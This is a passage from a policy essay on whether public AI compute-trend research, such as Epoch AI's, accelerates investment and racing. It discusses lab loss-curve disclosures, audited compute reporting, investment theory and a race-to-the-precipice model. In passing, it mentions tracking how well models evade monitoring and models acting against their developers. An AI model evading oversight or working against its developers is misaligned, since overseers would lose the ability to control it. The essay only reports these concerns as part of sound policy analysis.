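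Private figures are also harder to use in an argument. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch that all camps in Washington have a high level of trust in its work. Epoch would struggle to keep that trust if a congressional aide cited one of its numbers at a hearing and the other side couldn't look up the source.

Governments could also measure compute themselves, using customs records, electricity meters and intelligence that researchers don't have. But statistical offices normally publish what they collect, and investors read official statistics closely. An official series on AI compute would give investors much the same information as public research does, with a government's authority behind it. Classifying the series would keep it from legislators and other countries as well as from investors.

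The table compares these options with disclosure by the AI companies themselves, often called labs, and with public research.

| Source of the figures | Who sees them | Who can check them | What reaches investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential reports | Officials of the government that collects them | The same officials, using company records | Almost nothing, unless someone leaks |
| Private briefings | The people whom the researchers invite | The audience, if it also gets the underlying data | Nothing, unless investors are clients too |
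| A government's own measurements | Officials, and everyone else if they publish | Officials, and outsiders if the method is public | Everything in a published series |
| Disclosure by the labs | Everyone | Auditors with access to internal data | Everything, often in more detail than outsiders can estimate |
| Public trend research | Everyone | Anyone, but without the developer's records | Everything |

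### People who cannot demand the data

The case for public research is strongest for readers who have no legal power over AI companies. California's Assembly committee was in this position in June 2024, when its staff relied on a blog post and a leak. The federal reporting duty was in force that month but didn't help them, because the reports went to the Commerce Department. The staff didn't use Epoch's public estimates either, so publishing data doesn't guarantee that the people who need it will find it.

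A small state can't make an American developer report anything, and it has no intelligence agency counting chips. It still has to decide whether to build a data centre, rent computing power abroad or do neither. A utility can ask a customer about its plans for one site, but not for the rest of the country.

Journalists depend on public data to question what companies tell them. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that information about AI and its risks had come mainly from the AI companies. A reporter who doubts a company's figure needs another estimate from someone outside the company.

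### The loss curves

In late 2026, AI labs began to publish internal figures that outsiders had never been able to estimate well. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their loss figures to help with pacing. If companies will disclose such data themselves, governments may need outside researchers less.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published pretraining losses for OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI measures loss on text that the model didn't see in training. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

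loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual next token)

Here N is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.90 and a perplexity of about 2.5, so its average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among two and a half equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.70 gives a perplexity of 2.0.

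Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits for this and other measures, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70.

Within two days, Cotra and Denain (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take about nine years at the earlier rate and about 15 months at the later one.

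According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The set comes from OpenAI's own code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

The curves also can't be compared between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss per token of 0.90, while one that divides it into 1,300 has a loss per token of 0.69 and appears to have reached the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. Measuring loss per character on a common test set would remove this difference, but an outside body would have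 to run the test.

### Why Kaplan thinks loss is a poor sole limit

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve twelve days after OpenAI's and raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and a grading system rewards good results. OpenAI's o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. Faisal reports a similar pattern at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

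The other objections, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises for Chinese readers, concern how developers would respond. A developer could avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing its training in ways that make the measured loss worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model can be very capable, but it gives a probability of zero to every token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick immediately, but a developer could probably find subtler ones.

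A limit on pre-training would also encourage developers to focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely than pre-training to produce a model that acts against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would have developers track loss along with how capable their models are after all training, how well the models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agree that a limit on loss would be incomplete. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while obeying the limit, and could then advance very quickly if they abandoned it. They still think the proposal would do good, because companies could improve a basic standard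 once they had one.

### Measurements from inside the companies

Anthropic had already published figures on its own research in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Nobody outside the company could have estimated this number from chip counts or benchmark scores. But it depends heavily on what Anthropic counts as leading, and readers have no second estimate to compare it with.

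A review by METR (2026) gives a specific reason to want evidence from outside AI companies. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating research, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and thought the sample was too small to support the argument. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR needed Anthropic's private material to examine the survey and outside evidence to reach a view on the risk.

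In a longer assessment in the autumn, METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, interviewed employees, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The uncertainty was large, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Readers can't examine most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had kept the right to tell readers that material had been redacted and whether this affected the findings.

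Companies sometimes redact less than this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and except where METR noted otherwise, they withheld nothing important to its conclusions. But the report assessed whether AI agents might act against their developers, which is a less commercially sensitive subject than research speed.

METR doesn't need a company's permission to test a public model. In the same month as the Anthropic assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that public models were rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that their capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Tests like these give readers some evidence of rapid progress that Anthropic can't redact, but they can't show how fast the company's research is going or anything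 about its unreleased models.

### Audited disclosure of compute

Pacing will work only if companies can tell whether their rivals are slowing down. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. A competitor has little chance of confirming such a delay from outside.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish audited disclosures of how they use their compute. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or program that started it. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by purpose. Capabilities research would include any work that helps to make models more capable, such as experiments, data generation and training, even if it also improves safety. The company would publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every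 two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the category for other research. An independent auditor would verify the disclosure.

In their example, capabilities research takes about 66% of a company's compute before pacing and 20% afterwards, while the share that serves customers rises to 51%. In a newsletter version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. They say they aren't very confident in any single detail.

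A company could cheat by using outside compute that isn't in the log, or by labelling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen think extra audit measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to mislead. They also want companies to disclose the figures through a channel that carries legal liability, such as financial reports. That would discourage false figures, but it would also give the figures directly to investors, with better guarantees than Epoch can give.

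### Whether outside research becomes redundant

Disclosure is clearly better than outside estimates for determining the compute used in individual training runs, as Anthropic's correction in December showed. On several other questions, disclosure makes outside research more useful because it gives outsiders a definite figure to test.

If a company published only audited shares of its compute, readers would also need a figure for the total to know whether it had slowed down. Suppose that a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, and that its total compute then grows fourfold in a year. The 20% share now equals 80% of the original total, more than the 66% the company used before it began pacing. Under a 15% cap the figure would be 60%, only a little less than before. Fourfold growth is realistic. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch's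 Josh You, found that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. An independent count of a company's chips and data centres would also help an auditor find compute missing from the logs.

Outside researchers also supply some of the measures the labs use, such as the capabilities index behind Kaplan's comparison. If Kaplan's fuller system comes into use, a regulator will want somebody other than the developers to maintain that index.

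Disclosure is voluntary for now, and a company can stop when the burden becomes too great. Anthropic published its loss curve only after OpenAI had done so, and a few days after Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic, Google and other labs to do the same. The audited disclosures are only a proposal. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk teams, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include such evaluators. That would be a serious alternative to public estimates for American developers, but it wouldn't cover Chinese labs.

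Critics worried about spillovers have little reason to prefer disclosure by the labs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) used Anthropic's charts to describe three unreleased models from August, September and November, the last of them far ahead of the company's best public model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's curve as evidence that pre-training still improves models. An investor who had doubted this could draw the same conclusion from the curve, which is a better source than an outsider's estimate.

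### Delay, aggregation and withholding

Researchers can also publish later, publish less detail, or share some results with only a few people. How much each option hinders planning depends on who needs the data and how soon.

A six-month delay in publication would hardly matter to someone planning a power line or a law that will take two years to pass. If training runs grow fivefold a year, the current largest run would be about 2.2 times the size of the largest published one. Rivals would no longer see who currently leads, but pacing agreements would also suffer because companies would learn about a broken promise half a year late. The delay would also do little about the critics' main worry, because a chart of compute rising for 15 years is just as persuasive to a new investor without the last six months.

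Aggregation means publishing totals for the whole industry without naming companies. Electricity planners could do most of their work with such totals, and so could officials estimating how many models a threshold will cover. California already uses this method for safety incidents. Developers report them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is to publish anonymised, combined information every year from 2027. Totals for compute could reveal how much a company has, because there are few leading developers. If two of them own most of the chips, each can subtract its own from the total and get a good estimate of the other's. Officials also couldn't use totals to decide whether a rule applies to a particular model.

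Both options weaken the fourth premise. Most of the planners described above could manage with older or combined figures, as long as they were public. The people who need current data on named companies are mainly regulators, who can demand it, and those checking a lab's claims.

Withholding the evidence protects more, but readers then can't test the conclusion, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic. The protection may also be brief. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the redacted evidence included Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no private knowledge. If he was right, Anthropic published those figures within a month.

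Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis of the OpenAI curve, tried a mild form of restriction in 2020. She worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and had written a long draft report on when AI might transform the economy. She estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system capable of this, then used trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms to forecast when somebody could afford it. When she posted a link to the draft on LessWrong that September, she asked readers not to share it in ways that lost the detail, such as posting its main charts on Facebook or Twitter, because it might contain errors and didn't represent the foundation's official view.

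Cotra's stated reasons had nothing to do with investors or racing, so the case is only a partial precedent. Her informal restriction could make it less likely that a single chart would reach a large audience without its caveats. But anyone with the link could open the draft, and the forum's readers included employees of AI companies, who were among the people best placed to act on a forecast about compute.

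## What investors gain from trend research

An investor could read Cotra's draft as a forecast of when a transformative AI system might start to earn money, and of how much someone would have to spend first. The fifth premise of the defence is that investors would have spent about as much without this kind of research. Testing this premise requires some idea of how a published trend could change an investor's decision.

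### From a chart to a decision

Trend research can reduce investors' uncertainty about returns. A company that needs several years to build a chip factory can plan better if it knows that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Trend research can also draw investors' attention to AI. A fund manager who has never thought about the field may start asking questions after seeing a steep chart in a newspaper, even if the chart contains none of the answers. The article in *The Economist* that worried ofer in 2022 could have had this effect.

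Some figures mainly affect what investors buy. An investor who learns that developers will run short of electricity before chips may put money into power stations. Other figures can discourage investment. Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that the cost of training frontier language models was rising 3.5-fold a year. An investor could reasonably conclude that very few companies can keep up, and decide against funding a new developer.

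### An investment that can wait

The effect of uncertainty is less obvious than it seems, because most investors can wait. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) considers projects whose owner can choose when to spend the money but can't recover it afterwards. Its example is a factory, but the same numbers, in millions of dollars, work for a data centre.

Suppose the data centre costs $800 million and would earn $100 million this year. From next year it would earn $150 million a year if demand for AI rises, or $50 million if demand falls, and the investor considers the two equally likely. At an interest rate of 10%, a permanent yearly income that starts next year is worth ten times the yearly amount today. The expected profit from building now is therefore:

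−800 + 100 + 10 × (0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 50) = $300 million

The investor could instead wait a year and build only if demand has risen. In today's money, the expected profit is then:

0.5 × (10 × 150 − 800/1.1) ≈ $386 million

Building now would be profitable, but waiting is worth $86 million more because the investor avoids owning a data centre that nobody wants.

Now suppose a research group publishes a perfect forecast of demand today. If demand is going to rise, the investor builds at once and makes $800 million, and if it is going to fall, the investor doesn't build. Before anyone reads the forecast, the expected profit is $400 million, only $14 million more than from waiting. The chance that the investor builds is still 50%, so the expected number of data centres stays the same, but construction starts a year earlier.

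Real forecasts are much less certain than this. If p is the probability that demand will rise, building now is worth 1,000p − 200 and waiting is worth about 773p, so the investor builds now only if p is above 0.88. Research therefore matters most to investors who are already nearly convinced. A report that raises the investor's estimate from 50% to 70% doesn't change the decision, but one that raises it from 80% to 90% brings the whole $800 million forward by a year.

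Pindyck mentions that some companies can't wait because they must invest before a competitor does, and many AI developers would say this describes them. If the investor must build now or never, the expected profit of $300 million justifies building. With a perfect forecast, the same investor builds only half the time, so accurate research halves expected spending. But if the data centre costs $1.2 billion, an investor without a forecast expects to lose $100 million and stays out, while one with a perfect forecast builds half the time.

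Good information about compute trends can raise or lower total spending on AI, depending on what investors would have done without it. Critics who expect publication to increase spending assume that most affected investors were too pessimistic about AI. That was probably true of many people outside the field in 2022. It is harder to be sure about 2026, when some investors worry about a bubble.

### Private gain and social value

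An investor's profit from a forecast is also a poor guide to the forecast's value to everyone else. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge means learning early what everyone will eventually see, such as next year's weather. Discovery means finding something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as a property of a material. An estimate of this quarter's chip sales is foreknowledge, because the manufacturers will later report their revenue.

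In Hirshleifer's example, each person owns claims to 200 units of corn that pay out only if next year is good, and claims to 80 units that pay out only if it is bad. A good-year claim costs 0.3 units of today's corn and a bad-year claim costs 0.5. Someone who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell the 80 bad-year claims for 40 units of corn and buy 133 more good-year claims, ending up with 333 units at the expense of the people on the other side of the trades. If everybody gets the news at once, prices adjust immediately and nobody gains. The forecast doesn't increase the amount of corn, so the community as a whole should pay nothing for it.

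The forecast becomes useful when people can also choose what to grow. In Hirshleifer's model, each person can give up one unit of corn now to get 2.5 more units in either a good year or a bad one, but not both. At the original prices the bad-year crop is worth more, so everyone invests in that. Even someone who secretly knows that the year will be good does so, because they can profit by selling claims to the bad-year crop before those claims become worthless. Prices change only when the forecast is public, and everyone then grows the crop they will be able to harvest.

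Private reports to investors may do less to speed up AI development than public ones. If a hedge fund reads a private report and buys Nvidia shares from another fund, the direct effect is a change in who owns the shares. The purchase may also raise the share price a little and indirectly make it easier for companies to raise money. When the same information is public, the whole market can act on it, including the companies that decide what to build.

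Hirshleifer counted better-informed investment as a benefit because the farmers in his example harm nobody by growing more corn. If faster AI development puts other people at risk, better-informed investment can leave them worse off. Critics and defenders of trend research could therefore accept all of Hirshleifer's reasoning and still disagree about whether publication is good.

### The investors who use the research

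Epoch AI lists consultations in 2025 with the large investors Sequoia Capital, a venture-capital firm, and Bridgewater Associates, a hedge-fund manager, as well as with the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists Sequoia Capital Global Equities as having paid for research on how reinforcement learning results improve with scale, and Bridgewater's AIA Labs as a client in both 2025 and 2026. This list may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants would, to avoid subsidising its clients, and spends any profit on its mission, mainly on public research.

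Epoch AI's clients can also get more than the public does. *Work with our experts* lists answers within 24 hours, forecasts of the AI market and monitoring of data centres not yet in Epoch's database. According to Epoch's *General Disclaimer of Consulting Services*, none of this is investment advice. That may protect Epoch legally, but a fund can still use the answers to decide what to buy. Sevilla named investment among the decisions that need up-to-date data, and Epoch supports and charges for that use.

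Epoch also invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. Epoch therefore has a financial interest in other investors' optimism about AI, which is awkward for a neutral source of data. It could probably do without the investor clients, since Coefficient Giving granted it $22.7 million in October 2026, more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025.

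The free research reaches many more investors than the consultations do. In 2025 the venture-capital firm BOND published *Trends in Artificial Intelligence*, a long slide deck that used at least two of Epoch's datasets. It shows training compute growing 360% a year, or 4.6-fold, and the performance of leading AI supercomputers growing 150% a year. The training chart appears under a heading about high and rising compute costs, which are a reason for investors to be careful.

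Sequoia Capital's *2026*, an essay for founders published in January 2026, discusses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. METR had found that this length doubled about every seven months. Sequoia writes that if there is "one exponential curve to bet on", it is this one. Extending the curve, the firm projects that agents will complete tasks that would take an expert a day by 2028, and tasks that would take a year by 2034. Growth has since sped up, and in November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

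This is good evidence that Sequoia used public trend research to encourage others to build AI products, but much weaker evidence that the research changed the firm's own spending. A firm that had already decided to invest in AI agents would also look for a convincing chart to show founders.

### *AI in 2030*

Two of Epoch's publications from 2025 could encourage investors more directly. Google DeepMind commissioned one of them, *AI in 2030*, in which Epoch's researchers extend current trends to the end of the decade and look for anything that might interrupt them. They expect the largest training runs to reach 10^29 FLOP by 2030, about a thousand times the compute used for the leading models when the report was written. Each computing cluster for such runs would cost around $200 billion.

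The researchers then ask whether investment on this scale could be justified. The revenues of leading AI developers had been growing about threefold a year, and at that rate would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. If AI raised productivity across the economy, it would be worth trillions. They conclude that the investment could be justified, and that shortages of data, chips and electricity can probably be overcome. These findings would reassure an investor who was worried about any of these problems.

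Some of the evidence in *AI in 2030* comes from investors. The report cites chipmakers' share prices, which implied that the market expected AI to generate more than a trillion dollars a year, and companies' existing spending plans, which were consistent with the trend until at least 2028. A large investor who reads these passages is partly reading about what other large investors expect, and could have worked that out from share prices.

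The forecast is also partly circular. Compute keeps growing as long as investors keep paying for it, and they keep paying because they expect more compute to produce valuable AI. The researchers acknowledge this and call investment a key uncertainty. If a report like this makes investors more confident, it makes its own forecast more likely to come true. A critic could fairly call that a spillover, although any optimistic bank forecast can have the same effect.

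### GATE

The other publication is an economic model called GATE, which Epoch released in March 2025 with an interactive website. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), explains how the model's three parts fit together. Spending on chips and research increases the compute available for AI. More compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks people are now paid to do. That raises economic output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

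An imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output to invest at each point, aiming to give people as much consumption as possible over time, with later consumption counting for less. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so full automation would be worth a great deal, and the planner invests enormous sums to reach it sooner. According to Epoch's impact report, the planner puts over a fifth of the economy's yearly output back into AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. By comparison, Stargate, the data-centre project OpenAI announced that year, was a $500 billion commitment.

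Potlogea and Ho asked why real investors were spending so much less. One possibility is that an AI company captures only a small part of the benefit of its research, so it has less reason to fund it. Adding this to the model barely changed investment in 2025. They then made the planner uncertain about how much AI could do, with a 50% chance that it could never automate more than 30% of tasks. With both changes, investment fell to about 15% of world output.

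Almost all of that fall comes from the uncertainty, so Epoch's own model supports the idea that uncertainty holds back spending on AI. But this doesn't show that a report could raise that spending by trillions of dollars, because the planner in GATE learns what AI can do only by training larger models and seeing which tasks they automate. Real investors can learn something from reports, but they have also learned a great deal by watching what each new model can do.

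In *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, Epoch AI described an immediate investment of 20% of world output as unrealistic and advised against treating the results as precise predictions. The model has no competing companies, wages, prices or interest rates, so an investor can't use it to value a company. A government could use it to simulate the effects of a cap on large training runs or a tax on AI hardware.

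Despite those warnings, Potlogea and Ho thought that the results should move people at least somewhat towards the view that current investment was too low, and that if GATE were even close to right, there was no bubble. They added in brackets that readers should weigh this against the harms of AI development, which the model leaves out. For people who worry about AI risk, those harms are the main reason to care how much investors spend, so the omission makes the conclusion nearly useless to them. An investor could still easily quote the $25 trillion figure without the caveat about harms.

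### Warnings about limits

Epoch has published discouraging findings as well, some in the same documents. *AI in 2030* estimates that developers could use up the stock of public human-written text before 2027. The largest training runs of 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts of electricity, more than all but the largest power plants produce. GATE cites a 2024 study by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that the time it takes to move data between chips could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. The 10^29 FLOP that Epoch expects by 2030 is inside that range.

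An investor who took these limits seriously might put less money into companies whose plans depend on ever larger training runs. Epoch's researchers don't think the limits are that serious. They expect developers to replace human text with images, video and AI-generated data, and to spread large training runs over several sites. *AI in 2030* lists delays in moving data among the possible obstacles, but judges overall that none of them clearly prevents larger training runs before 2030.

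Identifying a shortage also shows people how to make money by ending it. The power section of *AI in 2030* mentions solar panels with batteries and off-grid gas generators, both of which can provide electricity quickly. The data section describes training data that will become more valuable, such as difficult software problems whose solutions a computer can check. Several former Epoch employees founded a company, Mechanize, to produce data for automating work. A warning that deters one person from investing in an AI lab may lead another to invest in its suppliers, which may help the lab grow faster.

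### What investors would have known anyway

Most of the money for AI infrastructure comes from a few very large companies. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. According to *Fortune* in October 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, these plans add up to as much as about $740 billion, about 80% more than in 2025.

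Published trend research probably didn't cause much of this increase. These companies rent out computing power or run their own AI services, so they can see how much customers are using and how many are waiting. They also negotiate directly with chipmakers. Three of them train leading models or, in Microsoft's case, have had close access to a developer that does. Sevilla's 2022 argument that major companies already had huge incentives applies well to them.

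Other investors can learn much of the same information from company accounts. Listed companies report their capital spending every quarter and usually say how much they expect to spend next. Since the autumn of 2026, investors have also had Anthropic's filing for its share sale and the loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Large investors can also talk to the people who build the models. Sequoia's essay thanks several readers of its drafts, including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. But for the rate of progress, Sequoia used METR's figure. Public measurements were evidently still useful to an investor with access to insiders, perhaps because a founder can check METR's figures but not a private conversation.

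Commercial analysts are another alternative. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, sells detailed data to subscribers and publishes some of its findings for free. *Software, meet your new user*, by the venture-capital firm Foundation Capital, combines METR's data with a SemiAnalysis projection that Anthropic's Claude Code would write over 20% of public code contributions on GitHub by the end of the year, up from 4%. If nonprofit researchers stopped publishing, investors would probably buy more from firms like SemiAnalysis.

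Commercial research isn't a perfect substitute, though. Sequoia and Bridgewater could afford any analyst they liked, and both still paid Epoch, so they must have expected to learn something they couldn't get as cheaply elsewhere. What they learned may have made them money without adding to AI spending, as in Hirshleifer's corn market, but their payments show that even well-connected investors don't already know everything Epoch can tell them.

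How much investors gain also depends on whether we imagine losing only Epoch's research or all public research on compute trends. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published a chart of rapidly growing training compute in 2018, when they worked at OpenAI and Epoch didn't exist. *AI in 2030* cites their work as an earlier example of its own method. Investors would still have had that chart and others like it without Epoch, but more of them might have been slow to notice the trends if nobody had ever published them. A donor writing in Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI* was not very worried about attracting more attention to AI, because so many people already believed it was important. That argument is convincing for the years since ChatGPT, but less so for earlier years.

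Outsiders' opinions may have begun to matter more. A company that can pay for data centres out of its earnings can ignore investors who doubt the plan. But in October 2026 The Next Web reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. Companies in that position depend more on lenders and shareholders, who know less than managers do and may rely more on public research. Premise 5 is therefore more likely to hold for spending in 2025 than in later years.

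### The total, the timing and the direction

No study has measured how much public trend research has increased AI investment, brought it forward, or shifted it between uses. The client lists and quotations show that investors read the research, but not what they would have done without it. Researchers could check whether share prices change on the days when Epoch publishes major reports, but a price change would not show that anyone had built an extra data centre.

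Even an effect worth billions of dollars would be hard to detect when spending is growing 80% in a year. If publication had raised the four companies' 2026 spending by 1%, the increase would be $7.4 billion, nearly 1,500 times Epoch's 2025 budget. It would also be equivalent to all of the spending happening about six days earlier. A critic could object to this increase because $7.4 billion is a lot of extra spending for a small nonprofit to have caused, while a defender could reply that six days make almost no difference to how well prepared governments are.

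Even an effect that small seems doubtful for the largest companies. Trend research more plausibly affects when people outside the industry invest, such as a pension fund that has been waiting for better evidence before it lends money for data centres. In Pindyck's terms, these investors can wait and are almost convinced. Some would have invested within a year or two anyway, as evidence from new models accumulated, so the research would mainly lead them to invest sooner.

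There is better evidence that trend research affects what money is spent on than that it affects how much is spent. Sequoia, for example, used METR's curve to advise founders to build products around long-running agents. *AI in 2030* describes which shortages developers will face. Such information can speed up AI even if total spending stays the same. Suppose a developer has enough chips to use two gigawatts of electricity, but only one gigawatt is available. Another billion dollars' worth of chips would sit unused, while a billion dollars' worth of generators would put idle chips to work. Someone who looked only at total investment would miss the effect of research that identified the electricity shortage.

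## Whether the same figures help rivals race

Data about competitors can also speed up AI development without anyone spending more. Suppose a developer uses 400,000 H100s for training and 100,000 for safety research, and then learns that a rival trains on 500,000. It can match the rival by moving the safety researchers' chips to training.

According to the race-map objection, competitors act differently when they see figures on who leads, by how much and through which input, even if total investment doesn't change. A company that finds it is behind may skip tests, release a model early or outbid others for the input that explains the gap. The objection holds only if the company learned something new from the figures and its response made AI more dangerous. A company might instead respond to the same figures by giving up on frontier models, which leaves fewer companies in the race.

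### Rivalry between companies

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much computing capacity the leading developers had at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Anthropic probably had more than a million, and xAI had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000. The author called these estimates more tentative than Epoch's standard data, but a manager at xAI could still learn from them that OpenAI had more than twice xAI's capacity.

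OpenAI didn't need Epoch to compare its capacity with Anthropic's. It had already done so in an internal memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI's at 1.9. Epoch used that memo as part of its evidence about Anthropic.

Developers were also competing for chips before the estimates came out. In April 2026 Anthropic signed large new contracts with Amazon and Google. It also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of renting chips had risen by about 30%. When chips are this scarce, a developer that secures more leaves fewer for its rivals, which is what worries critics of the race map. But Epoch's report described deals that companies had already made, so it can't have caused them.

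Published compute figures are most likely to change the plans of smaller developers and newcomers, which are also the companies least able to catch up by buying chips.

### Rivalry between states

When two American companies race each other, the US government can use public figures to impose one rule on both, but no authority can do that to the United States and China. States can also respond to the figures in ways that companies can't, such as subsidising data centres, relaxing permits, restricting exports or spying.

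Epoch AI's capabilities index lists each developer's country, so readers can use it to compare countries. In the table from the end of 2025, the first American model above 145 points is OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and the first Chinese one is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, from July, which put China about three months behind. But by December, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154, no Chinese model in the table had reached 146, so the lag had grown to at least eight months.

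The Qwen3 score could plausibly be anywhere from 142 to 148. The best score in the table rose by about one point a month during 2025, so that range covers nearly six months of progress. An official who wants money for a race can quote the three-month lag, and one who thinks the United States has time for more safety testing can quote the eight-month lag. The choice of unit also matters. At the growth rates used earlier for export controls, a fivefold gap in compute is equivalent to a seven-month lag, but the compute figure sounds like a safe lead while the lag in months sounds like a close race.

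### A model in which knowledge adds to the danger

The theoretical case for the objection starts with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, who modelled a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. It succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the result depends on ability and the harder it is for a weak team to win by cutting safety.

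Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all of them. A small case with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, shows how the conditions differ.

With no information, each team expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. But it would also add 10 points to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team wins anyway, or 5 points overall. The team gains nothing, so it stays at full safety.

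A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half that capability, because a weak team will probably lose unless it takes risks. When both capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. With e = 1, the weaker team gets nothing from losing, so it keeps cutting safety to overtake the leader until it has none left to cut. The leader can't be overtaken only if its own safety is no greater than the gap in capability.

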